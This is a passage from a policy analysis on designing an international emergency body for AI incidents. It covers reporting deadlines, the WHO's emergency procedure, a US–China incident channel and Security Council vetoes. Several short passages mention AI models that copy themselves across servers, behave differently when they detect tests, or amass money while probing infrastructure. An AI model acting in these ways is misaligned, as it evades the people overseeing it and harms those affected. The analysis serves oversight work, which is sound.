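The nuclear rule was a response to Chernobyl. When the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Within five months, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety.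 The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and has no procedure for challenging a state that stays silent. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

The missing procedure matters less for reactors than it would for AI, because fallout sets off other countries' monitors. Outbreaks also leave traces, since people fall ill and doctors talk about the cases. An AI model copied to a private server may leave no trace that an outsider can find. An AI body could therefore rely less on outside detection than the WHO or the IAEA does, and would depend more on disclosures the law requires from developers.

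### What AI companies must report, and when

The main deadlines come from two sets of EU rules and one Californian law. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable general models. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of advanced models since January 2026.

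| Rule | First report goes to | Event | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | National regulator | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
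| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Police or another suitable authority | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement in it. Both EU rules let a company send an incomplete report and complete it later. Under the Code, companies send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law, gives developers 72 hours to report.

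The EU's Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, but they have no fixed number of days in which to do it. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A provider has no duty to report under Article 73 until the law treats its system as high-risk.

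These deadlines are much too slow for an emergency, though they suit a regulator that wants to learn from accidents. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices on 10 March. Under the Code, the first report could arrive as late as 15 March, two weeks after the theft. Under SB 53, as noted earlier, the developer would not have to report the theft to the authorities if it hurt nobody.

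These rules also don't require anyone to notify a country outside the EU. An EU country's regulator must report a serious incident to the Commission immediately, and California's emergency office may report one to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If the weights turned up on a server in Brazil, the Brazilian government would be told only if someone chose to tell it.

The EU has one route that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model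 and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

This power is the closest thing in AI law to the WHO's use of unofficial reports, because the panel can act on suspicion. There appears to be no public record of the panel sending an alert, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't, since Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts. The panel's sixty outside experts can notice odd behaviour in a released model, but they cannot see a developer's internal systems, where a theft or a loss of control would show up first.

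### A stricter national model

A March 2025 proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), would require much more of developers. It starts with the reporting rules in industries where a single failure can kill thousands. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms must report an escape within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a coming meltdown.

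Under Ortega's scheme, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose unacceptable dangers such as helping novices attack a power grid. An *incident* is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer has claimed that the model can't coach a non-expert through an attack on a substation, and somebody then uses it for that, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The first report briefly covers what happened, the effects and the steps taken so far. The agency staffs a phone line day and night, and it can coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order changes at all relevant developers.

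The definition is clever because it moves most of the argument about what counts to before release, when there is less pressure. An engineer on call can then compare the event with a list of claims instead of guessing whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster. But the definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event counts only if it weakens a claim they made. Ortega concedes this, and suggests that the agency review each case beforehand and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broader claims, however, require more judgement from the engineer. Ortega also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

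A bigger weakness today is that the scheme covers only publicly released models, whereas OpenAI's model entered the Australian service during an internal exercise. Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use, and after the events of summer 2026 that looks like the first thing to add.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Under a national regime, reports still stay inside one country. The arrangement that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the only one that would carry an AI warning directly between the two leading AI powers.

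*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had already proposed copying two Cold War agreements: the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and a 1971 agreement to use it to warn of nuclear accidents. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that when presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their delegations discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The two sides did not formally set up a dialogue.

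US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

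Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this text and the Chinese government's version, which has an "AI Dialogue" meeting in November and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it.

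In ordinary technical use, *superintelligence* (SI) means AI far beyond human ability, though the difference between "SI incident" and "AI incident" may be only one of branding. If a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download started attacking American hospitals, that would plainly be an AI incident, but an official looking for an excuse could argue that it wasn't an SI incident. A shared definition would remove that excuse with almost no effort.

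Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports him saying that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. That wording is narrower than the September proposal in one respect, because it does not clearly cover incidents involving models from third countries. Ruhl had imagined such a case, in which China discovers that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of a model that is now amassing money on stock markets and probing infrastructure.

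The remarks included no start date or explanation of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later the public documents still didn't name the staff, define a reportable incident or describe what the receiving side should do. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, Voice of America reported that month.

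So neither government has publicly settled the trigger, the operator or the response time. They may have agreed on some of these in private, as governments often do with crisis lines. It would be sensible to keep the phone number secret, but secrecy about the trigger is harder to defend, because American and Chinese companies will hold the first evidence and need to know what to pass on.

### What experts ask of the line

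Lim and Kok report that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants named contact points, emergency communication procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents. Sun also argues that the line can work without trust, because each side only has to accept that both are vulnerable. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche also calls for shared criteria and a common understanding of the response, warning that without them one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

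That mistake is the main concern of a group of American and Chinese security experts whose proposals appeared shortly before the September summit. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes their work. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the interference. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option is the most useful for AI because it lets an official call in the first ten minutes, before the cause is known. Establishing the cause could take days.

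Earlier crisis lines have a mixed record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China also ignored crisis lines during the 2023 spy balloon incident. As a success, Ruhl cites a 2020 call in which America's top general reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. Most such calls are secret, so nobody outside government can count the successes. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) classes the AI channel as a voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measure with no means of verification. On that view, the channel's value depends on regular use, and a monthly test call about something trivial might strengthen it more than another summit would.

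Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies points out that companies have no part in the plan. This looks like the most serious gap. If OpenAI takes five days to tell its own government, a line that connects two capitals in thirty seconds saves very little time. No one else is warned, either, unless the two governments agree to pass warnings on.

### Punished for reporting

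States also have a reason not to report, because other countries may respond with restrictions that hurt them. In late November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and South Africa reported it promptly. Within days Britain, the EU, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's announcement, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began.

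Under the health regulations, a state that imposes restrictions beyond the WHO's advice must give its reasons and choose measures no more intrusive than necessary. But the rules carry no penalty, and governments under pressure from frightened voters have ignored them. The same could happen with AI. If a government reported that a domestic developer had lost control of a model, thirty others might block every AI product from that country. The next government in that position would then have a reason not to report.

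Companies can have a strong financial incentive to hide incidents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million in lost business. If it stays quiet and the incident comes out anyway, it loses the same $50 million and pays a fine. Reporting saves it money only if the chance of discovery exceeds $50 million divided by the sum of $50 million and the fine. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which puts the threshold at 98%. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which lowers the threshold to about 8%. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of that maximum, the threshold is 45%.

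Heavy fines therefore help, but they also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its systems poorly will rarely miss one. Companies therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as to report them. Ortega leaves open how actively developers should search, and any regime with large fines would have to settle that.

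### Making it cheaper to report

Lowering the cost of reporting works as well as raising the fine. Suppose the developer could report in confidence and lose only $5 million, while discovery would still cost it $50 million plus California's $1 million fine. It would then gain from reporting whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 10%.

In the best-known scheme of this kind, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish the sender, and it waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the person filed a report within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. The scheme transfers only partly to AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, and an expert could often guess which one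 a report describes. The aviation scheme also excludes the disasters that an emergency body most needs to hear about. A narrower promise would suit AI better. Regulators would not use a prompt report as evidence against the company, but could still punish negligence that they proved by other means. This would disappoint victims who want to use the report in court, but it is probably worthwhile if the alternative is no report.

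Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery instead. SB 53 protects safety employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office opened its own channel for insiders in November 2025. These measures work best against a cover-up that lasts for weeks. In the first hours of an incident, few employees will know enough, or feel sure enough, to bypass their manager. An international body could treat a whistleblower's tip as the WHO treats a newspaper story, as grounds for asking the government concerned to verify it within 24 hours, even if the body isn't sure the tip is true.

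States that report need protection from other states, but the remedies here are weaker. Governments could agree in advance to limit any restrictions to the affected model and to offer technical help to countries that report early. Small and middle-sized countries might value that help, but the United States and China would get little from it, since each would worry more about what a report revealed to the other. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. A first message about an incident could likewise state only that it is under way, which systems it threatens and whether the sender has it under control.

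## An expert committee that advises one official: the WHO procedure and its record

In global health, the WHO's Director-General alone decides whether a reported event is an emergency. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who may overrule it. Designs for an AI emergency body borrow from this arrangement more often than from any other. Nearly every state has accepted it, and Directors-General have declared nine emergencies since 2009, some early, some late and one without the committee's recommendation, so designers can study the arrangement's failures as well as its successes.

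### From warning to declaration

The alarm's formal name is a *public health emergency of international concern*, or PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, it must endanger other states because disease could spread across borders, and it must be one that may need a coordinated international response. The current procedure is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), which revised the International Health Regulations. Articles 12, 15, 48 and 49 set out these steps:

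1. The Director-General assesses the information that has come in, mainly from the state where the event is happening.
2. If it looks like an emergency, the Director-General consults that state. They have 48 hours to agree.
3. The Director-General picks a committee from a standing roster of experts and sends it the evidence, along with any measures under consideration. It can meet by phone or video. The affected state may put its case but may not ask for a postponement.
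4. The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final decision.
5. The Director-General issues *temporary recommendations*, which are advice and bind nobody, and tells all states the decision, who sat on the committee and what it advised. The public gets the same information afterwards.

The Director-General appoints the experts on the roster and must add one for any state that asks. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state has a stake in the decision, but the other members easily outnumber its nominee.

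The order of these steps is not entirely fixed. If the state agrees that there is an emergency, Article 12 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views only on the recommendations, not on whether the emergency exists. The decision itself has to go through the committee only if the state and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, reads the article the same way. On this reading, the Director-General can declare an emergency at once if the state agrees. But a later paragraph of Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" when deciding, which implies that the committee must give its advice first. This contradiction had no practical effect until 2026, because every Director-General convened the committee before deciding.

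### Nine declarations

| Declared | Event | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | Supported it |
| May 2014 | Polio | Supported it |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | Supported it |
| February 2016 | Zika | Supported it |
| July 2019 | Ebola in DR Congo | Supported it, after advising against it three times |
| January 2020 | COVID-19 | Supported it, a week after failing to agree |
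| July 2022 | Mpox | Did not recommend it |
| August 2024 | Mpox, new strain | Supported it |
| May 2026 | Ebola in DR Congo and Uganda | Met two days later and agreed |

The WHO first used the procedure in 2009, for H1N1 influenza, and acted quickly. Katz (2009), in *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, reconstructs the timeline. Mexico's surveillance system detected unusual numbers of flu-like illnesses on 18 March, and Mexican officials notified the WHO's regional office in mid-April. On 18 April the United States reported two infected children in California. The committee met by teleconference on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day.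 A month later the virus had reached 46 countries, with about 13,000 cases and more than 90 deaths.

The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of causing needless alarm. The WHO had also kept the committee members' names secret while they worked, which made the criticism worse. Some governments went much further than the WHO had advised. They quarantined North American travellers who might never have been exposed to the virus and blocked American pork, although cooked pork does not transmit it.

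The WHO made the opposite mistake in West Africa. It reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. Broberg (2020), in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, reports that the later inquiries were unanimously critical, and that some thought better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of those deaths. That judgement covers the whole response, and nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration alone would have saved, because the affected countries also lacked clinics, laboratories and money.

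COVID-19 shows how a committee can gain a power that the rules do not give it. Fifteen experts discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and failed to agree. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by one of those experts, explains that no declaration followed because one requires the committee's consensus. The regulations contain no such requirement and leave the decision to the Director-General, whatever the committee thinks. If Jee's account reflects how the members understood their role, deference had given the committee something close to a veto.

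The committee met again on 30 January, when the virus was spreading between people outside China. This time it agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. China's confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to more than 7,000 in the week between the meetings.

Two years later, in July 2022, Tedros did not wait for consensus. Mpox was spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared before, and he declared an emergency although the committee had not recommended it. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) cites an interpretation of this as an attempt to reassert the WHO's authority after COVID-19 had damaged trust in it. The regulations also allow the Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support. When a committee splits, it is still useful for the official to know that informed people disagreed about the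 same evidence, but the official must then decide which mistake would be worse.

### May 2026: the declaration came first

In May 2026 Tedros went further by declaring an emergency before any committee had met. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa had identified the cause of a cluster of deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri as Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the health ministers of DR Congo and Uganda and made the declaration early on 17 May. (A report from the WHO's regional office gives the date as 16 May, but the declaration is dated 17 May.) The committee met on 19 May and agreed. At a briefing the next day, Tedros confirmed that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening the committee (WHO, 2026).

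On the reading above, Article 12 had allowed this since the 2005 regulations took effect, and the 2024 amendments barely touched the relevant paragraph. The change was a new willingness to use the power. Both governments' cooperation also helped. If DR Congo had objected, Tedros would have had to spend up to 48 hours seeking agreement and then hear the committee's views before deciding.

The evidence on 17 May was thin. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the text of the declaration, lists eight confirmed cases in Ituri, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, plus two confirmed cases in Uganda. It reports significant uncertainty about how many people were infected and how far the virus had spread, but argues that the outbreak was probably much bigger than the count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and clusters of unexplained deaths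 were appearing across the province. The two people infected in Uganda were apparently unconnected travellers from DR Congo who had turned up sick in Kampala within a day of each other.

Later case counts supported the argument. By 20 May DR Congo had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones, although part of that rise must reflect people looking harder for cases. The first version of the declaration also included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions, but a second test came back negative. The WHO corrected the text the same day, and the declaration remained in force because it had never depended on that case alone.

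Formal recommendations have to wait for the committee, so Tedros attached provisional advice to the declaration. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) replaced it on 22 May with recommendations that varied by risk, with the most for the two affected countries, fewer for their neighbours and the fewest for everyone else. It took a week to get from the laboratory result to formal recommendations.

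Most of the delay had come earlier. Officials quoted in Anderson (2026), *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*, thought the virus had been circulating for a couple of months. Its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, the usual test detects a different species of Ebola, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres through a war zone to a laboratory that could identify it. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that the WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. The decision took two days out of roughly sixty, so an instant decision would have shortened the total by only about 3%.

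The fast declaration did not produce a good response. Against WHO advice, the United States barred travellers from DR Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog also blames the cancellation of about 80% of US global health awards, which ended the jobs of thousands of community health workers who used to spot outbreaks. Uganda brought its outbreak under control, with no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the epidemic in DR Congo was still growing fast, which the committee called a matter of grave concern. In late November the WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations.

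The declaration had some effects that a speech would not have had. Courts and governments had treated the COVID-19 declaration as grounds for domestic emergency measures, although it was not binding. Outside bodies also tie their plans to PHEIC declarations. One international effort aims to produce tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of such a declaration, and *Day Zero* (2026), from its secretariat, IPPS, counts the days from 17 May. An AI developer could make a similar promise, such as releasing certain logs to investigators within six hours of an international declaration.

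### The outbreak that stayed below the line

By late April 2026, passengers on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* had fallen ill with the Andes strain of hantavirus. By 13 May there were 11 cases and three deaths, and the virus seemed to have passed between people on board. The fatality rate was 27%, compared with 33% for the Ebola outbreak when Tedros declared it an emergency. The passengers came from several countries and the story made headlines around the world, but the WHO did not declare an emergency.

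In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference mostly to how the two viruses spread. Hantavirus usually passes from rodents to people but not from person to person. Ebola spreads through families and hospitals, and this outbreak was in a conflict zone with a busy border. They also think politics played a part. After 2014 the WHO had strong reasons not to be late on Ebola again, and it had no comparable experience with hantavirus.

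The WHO declared the hantavirus outbreak over on 2 July (allAfrica, 2026), while Ebola was still spreading. One good outcome does not prove that the decision was right, but the reasoning behind it was sound and would work for AI. Withdrawing a dangerous chatbot stops the harm, but it may be impossible to withdraw a model that copies itself from server to server.

### The quarrel over a yes-or-no alarm

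A PHEIC is either declared or not, so in January 2020 the committee had to choose between the highest alert and none. Its members and Tedros both complained that this was too crude. A review panel had already suggested an intermediate alert in 2015, after the West African epidemic. When governments began revising the regulations in 2022, some proposed a traffic-light system, in which the WHO could issue an amber alert for an event that was serious in one region or still developing. Negotiators reduced the amber level to an "early action alert" consisting of information and non-binding advice, then dropped it altogether.

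They instead added a level above the PHEIC. Since September 2025 the Director-General has been able to declare a *pandemic emergency*. The event must already be a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, and it must meet four further conditions: it is spreading widely within and between countries, it exceeds what their health systems can handle, it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and it needs rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. For each of the first three, a high risk that it will happen is enough.

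Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, think the negotiators chose well. In their view an amber alert would add procedure without adding action, because the WHO already sends governments early warnings through a secure website and publishes news of outbreaks. They argue that responses are held up by a lack of money and political will, and they see no reason to expect states that underfund the response to a full emergency to fund the response to an intermediate one. The new tier gives a legal definition to the word "pandemic", which did prompt governments to act in 2020. Tedros used the word on 11 March with no basis in the regulations, and a review committee later found that most countries substantially stepped up their response only after that.

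Their evidence that the word "pandemic" influenced governments is weaker than it looks, because Italy had locked down the whole country two days before Tedros used it. Governments were watching Italian hospitals fill up as they listened to him, and nobody can separate the two influences.

The legal scholar David Fidler is unimpressed by the reform as a whole. He argues in Think Global Health's *The Amendments to the International Health Regulations Are Not a Breakthrough* that the main changes misdiagnose what went wrong during COVID-19 and obscure disagreements between states. Zhang and Guo report the related criticism that the new tier is "a change that made no changes". This is hard to rebut for January 2020, because the committee hesitated at the bottom of the scale and an extra level at the top would not have helped it.

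In 2026, though, the top level had a benefit that neither side seems to have stressed. Tedros could announce an international emergency and add in the same sentence that it was not a pandemic emergency. Because a higher level now existed, the PHEIC started to work as a middle one. The higher level will matter more once the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that states adopted in 2025, takes effect, because a pandemic emergency would then trigger the treaty's rules on sharing medicines and technology. In July 2026 governments were still negotiating an annex on access to pathogen samples (The Independent Panel, *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait*, 2026).

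For AI, the arguments against an amber level seem right about formal declarations but wrong if applied to every lesser warning. The "alert" outcome in the escalation framework described earlier is valuable mostly because it can reach other developers and governments quickly. An alert will arrive too late if a committee has to meet first, so a duty officer should be able to send one, just as WHO staff can post an outbreak notice without convening a committee.

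### A second alarm, in Addis Ababa

The WHO is no longer the only international body that can declare a health emergency. In 2022 the African Union made its health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), autonomous and gave it the power to declare a *public health emergency of continental security* after consulting the affected states. This was partly a response to COVID-19, when richer countries got vaccines before African ones.

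Africa CDC first used the power on 13 August 2024, when 13 African countries had reported 17,541 mpox cases and 517 deaths. The WHO had ended its first mpox emergency the year before, although the disease was still spreading in Africa. It declared a second on 14 August, but it had called its committee together the week before, so Africa CDC's declaration may not have forced the WHO's. Evaborhene leaves the question open, while arguing that a regional body can act faster and with a better understanding of local conditions. A one-day lead in a single case is weak evidence that regional bodies are faster. The African Union's release of $10.4 million after the declaration is better evidence that the power matters. In May 2026 Africa CDC consulted its own experts and then made a declaration in parallel with the WHO's.

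Letting a second body declare an emergency protects against an official who hesitates, but it makes false alarms more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two bodies misses one in five real emergencies and wrongly declares one in ten harmless cases to be emergencies. If they judge independently, both will miss only 4% of real emergencies, but at least one will raise a false alarm in 19% of harmless cases. In practice they would rely on much of the same data, so the gain would be smaller. Zhang and Guo worry instead that regional alarms would split the world into blocs that look after themselves.

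The case for letting regional bodies issue their own warnings is stronger for AI than for public health, because politics is the most likely reason a global body would stay silent. If a global body hesitated to name an incident at an American or Chinese laboratory, the EU or the African Union could still warn its members. But they would need the facts, and a regional body with no developers on its territory would often have to get them from outside.

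### What carries over to AI

Epidemiologists can make a rough estimate of the size of an Ebola outbreak from eight confirmed cases because they know how the disease spreads, how long it incubates and how earlier outbreaks grew. If a developer found one copy of its model on a server it does not control, there would be no earlier outbreaks to help estimate whether one copy exists or a thousand. Tests may not settle what the model will do either, since it can behave differently when it detects a test. An AI committee would therefore often have to decide without anything like a case count.

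An AI body could borrow more from how the WHO handled evidence in its May 2026 declaration than from the kind of evidence it used. The WHO separated what laboratories had confirmed from what officials suspected, stated what was unknown, and argued from indirect signs that the true situation was probably worse. An AI body could do the same with server logs, unexplained network traffic and reports from other developers. It should also expect to have to drop a fact or two on the first day, as the WHO dropped its case in Kinshasa, and avoid basing a declaration on any single fact. A safety test designed around known failures can miss a new one as it spreads, just as the Congolese tests missed Bundibugyo because they were designed to detect a more common species.

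Consultation is harder to copy. A health ministry usually runs or supervises the hospitals and laboratories that produce the facts, so the WHO learns a lot by consulting it. In an AI incident the company has the facts, and its government may know little beyond the company's first report. "The state where the event is occurring" is also hard to identify when the developer is in California, the servers are in Ireland and the victims are in Kenya. An AI procedure should probably have the official consult the developer and its home government together, for a fixed number of hours, and only inform everyone else. The rule that nobody may postpone the meeting is worth copying word for word. So is the provision that lets the Director-General appoint technical advisers to the committee, because the developer's engineers could then explain their system without having a say in the advice.

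The traditional procedure can also be too slow for AI. Convening a committee within forty-eight hours was impressive in 2009. In the British test of July 2026, AI agents acted against real targets for three days before anyone noticed, and staff then shut them down within about an hour. A committee that met two days after the discovery would have met after the agents had been stopped. If it had been impossible to shut them down, two days would have been far too long to wait. The sequence used in May 2026, in which the official declares an emergency within hours and the experts review the decision as soon as enough of them can join a call, suits AI better than the traditional one.

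A drawback of this order is that a committee that disagrees with a declaration has to contradict its own organisation publicly. Anderson quotes the chair of the 2026 committee, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to judge whether the event was an emergency. This may have been only a loose phrase at a press conference, and with 51 confirmed cases the members would very likely have agreed anyway. In an AI case with weaker evidence, the habit of supporting a decision already made would be dangerous. The committee would be more useful if its task were to decide afresh whether the emergency exists, and if the rules required the official to answer any disagreement in writing.

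Finding the experts may be the hardest part of setting up a similar committee for AI. The WHO can draw on universities, hospitals and public laboratories in nearly every country, and most of these people have no financial stake in whether an outbreak counts as an emergency. But many of the people who best understand an advanced AI model work for the company that built it or for a competitor, and many who have left still own shares. There are independent experts in the national AI safety institutes, in universities and on the EU's scientific panel, but few of them have worked on the systems they would have to judge. It would be reasonable to choose independent experts even if they have somewhat less inside knowledge, provided that company engineers have to answer questions on the committee's call.

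The body would have to recruit these experts beforehand, check their interests and arrange their security clearances. It would also need many more of them than the minimum for a valid meeting. If that minimum is ten and each expert has a one-in-three chance of answering within an hour, enough would answer about 96% of the time with a roster of 45, but only a little more than half the time with a roster of 30. Both figures assume that the experts' absences are unrelated, which would be untrue if most of them lived in the same time zone and the call came at night.

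States let the WHO Director-General declare an emergency largely because they remain free to ignore the recommendations that follow. If an AI body copied this procedure but made the declaration binding, so that it automatically shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people, one official would have a power that no Director-General has had. Zhang and Guo argue that emergency decisions under scientific uncertainty depend on trust built beforehand, and a new AI body would start with very little. From the first day, one official could reasonably have the power to issue declarations that only inform and advise, but governments would probably insist on voting on any shutdown order.

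## Council votes, blocking votes and automatic triggers

When governments voting on an emergency measure disagree or can't decide in time, the voting rule determines what happens. Under most international rules, the measure does not go ahead, which is right if the alarm is false but can be disastrous if it is real. Some rules reverse this default, so that a measure goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Others skip the vote and start the measure when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Each of these approaches avoids the main weakness of the WHO model, its dependence on one official's judgement, but can fail in ways that a single official would not.

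### The Security Council and its vetoes

The Security Council has fifteen members, of which five are permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, with no permanent member voting against. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. A single permanent member can therefore stop a measure by voting against it, and any seven members can stop one by not voting in favour.

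The Security Council can meet within hours because every member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, it condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It has responded much more slowly to disease. Its 2014 finding on Ebola came about six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency. Its first resolution on COVID-19 came on 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO's declaration, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO.

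The veto is a particular problem for AI because the permanent members that hold it are home to most leading developers. Most are American or Chinese, and two of the best-known others, Google DeepMind and Mistral, have their headquarters in London and Paris. If a South Korean laboratory lost control of a model, the Council could order measures as long as no permanent member objected, but if the laboratory were American or Chinese, its home government could veto even a finding that the event threatened international peace. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on binding measures, so that government could vote on measures concerning its own laboratory.

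A serious argument for the veto is that it keeps the Council from issuing orders that a permanent member would refuse to follow. If the Council ordered the United States to shut down a data centre and the United States refused, the other members would have to accept the refusal or try to enforce the order against a nuclear power. But the veto also blocks findings that nobody would have to enforce, and those may be the most useful thing the Council could provide in an AI emergency.

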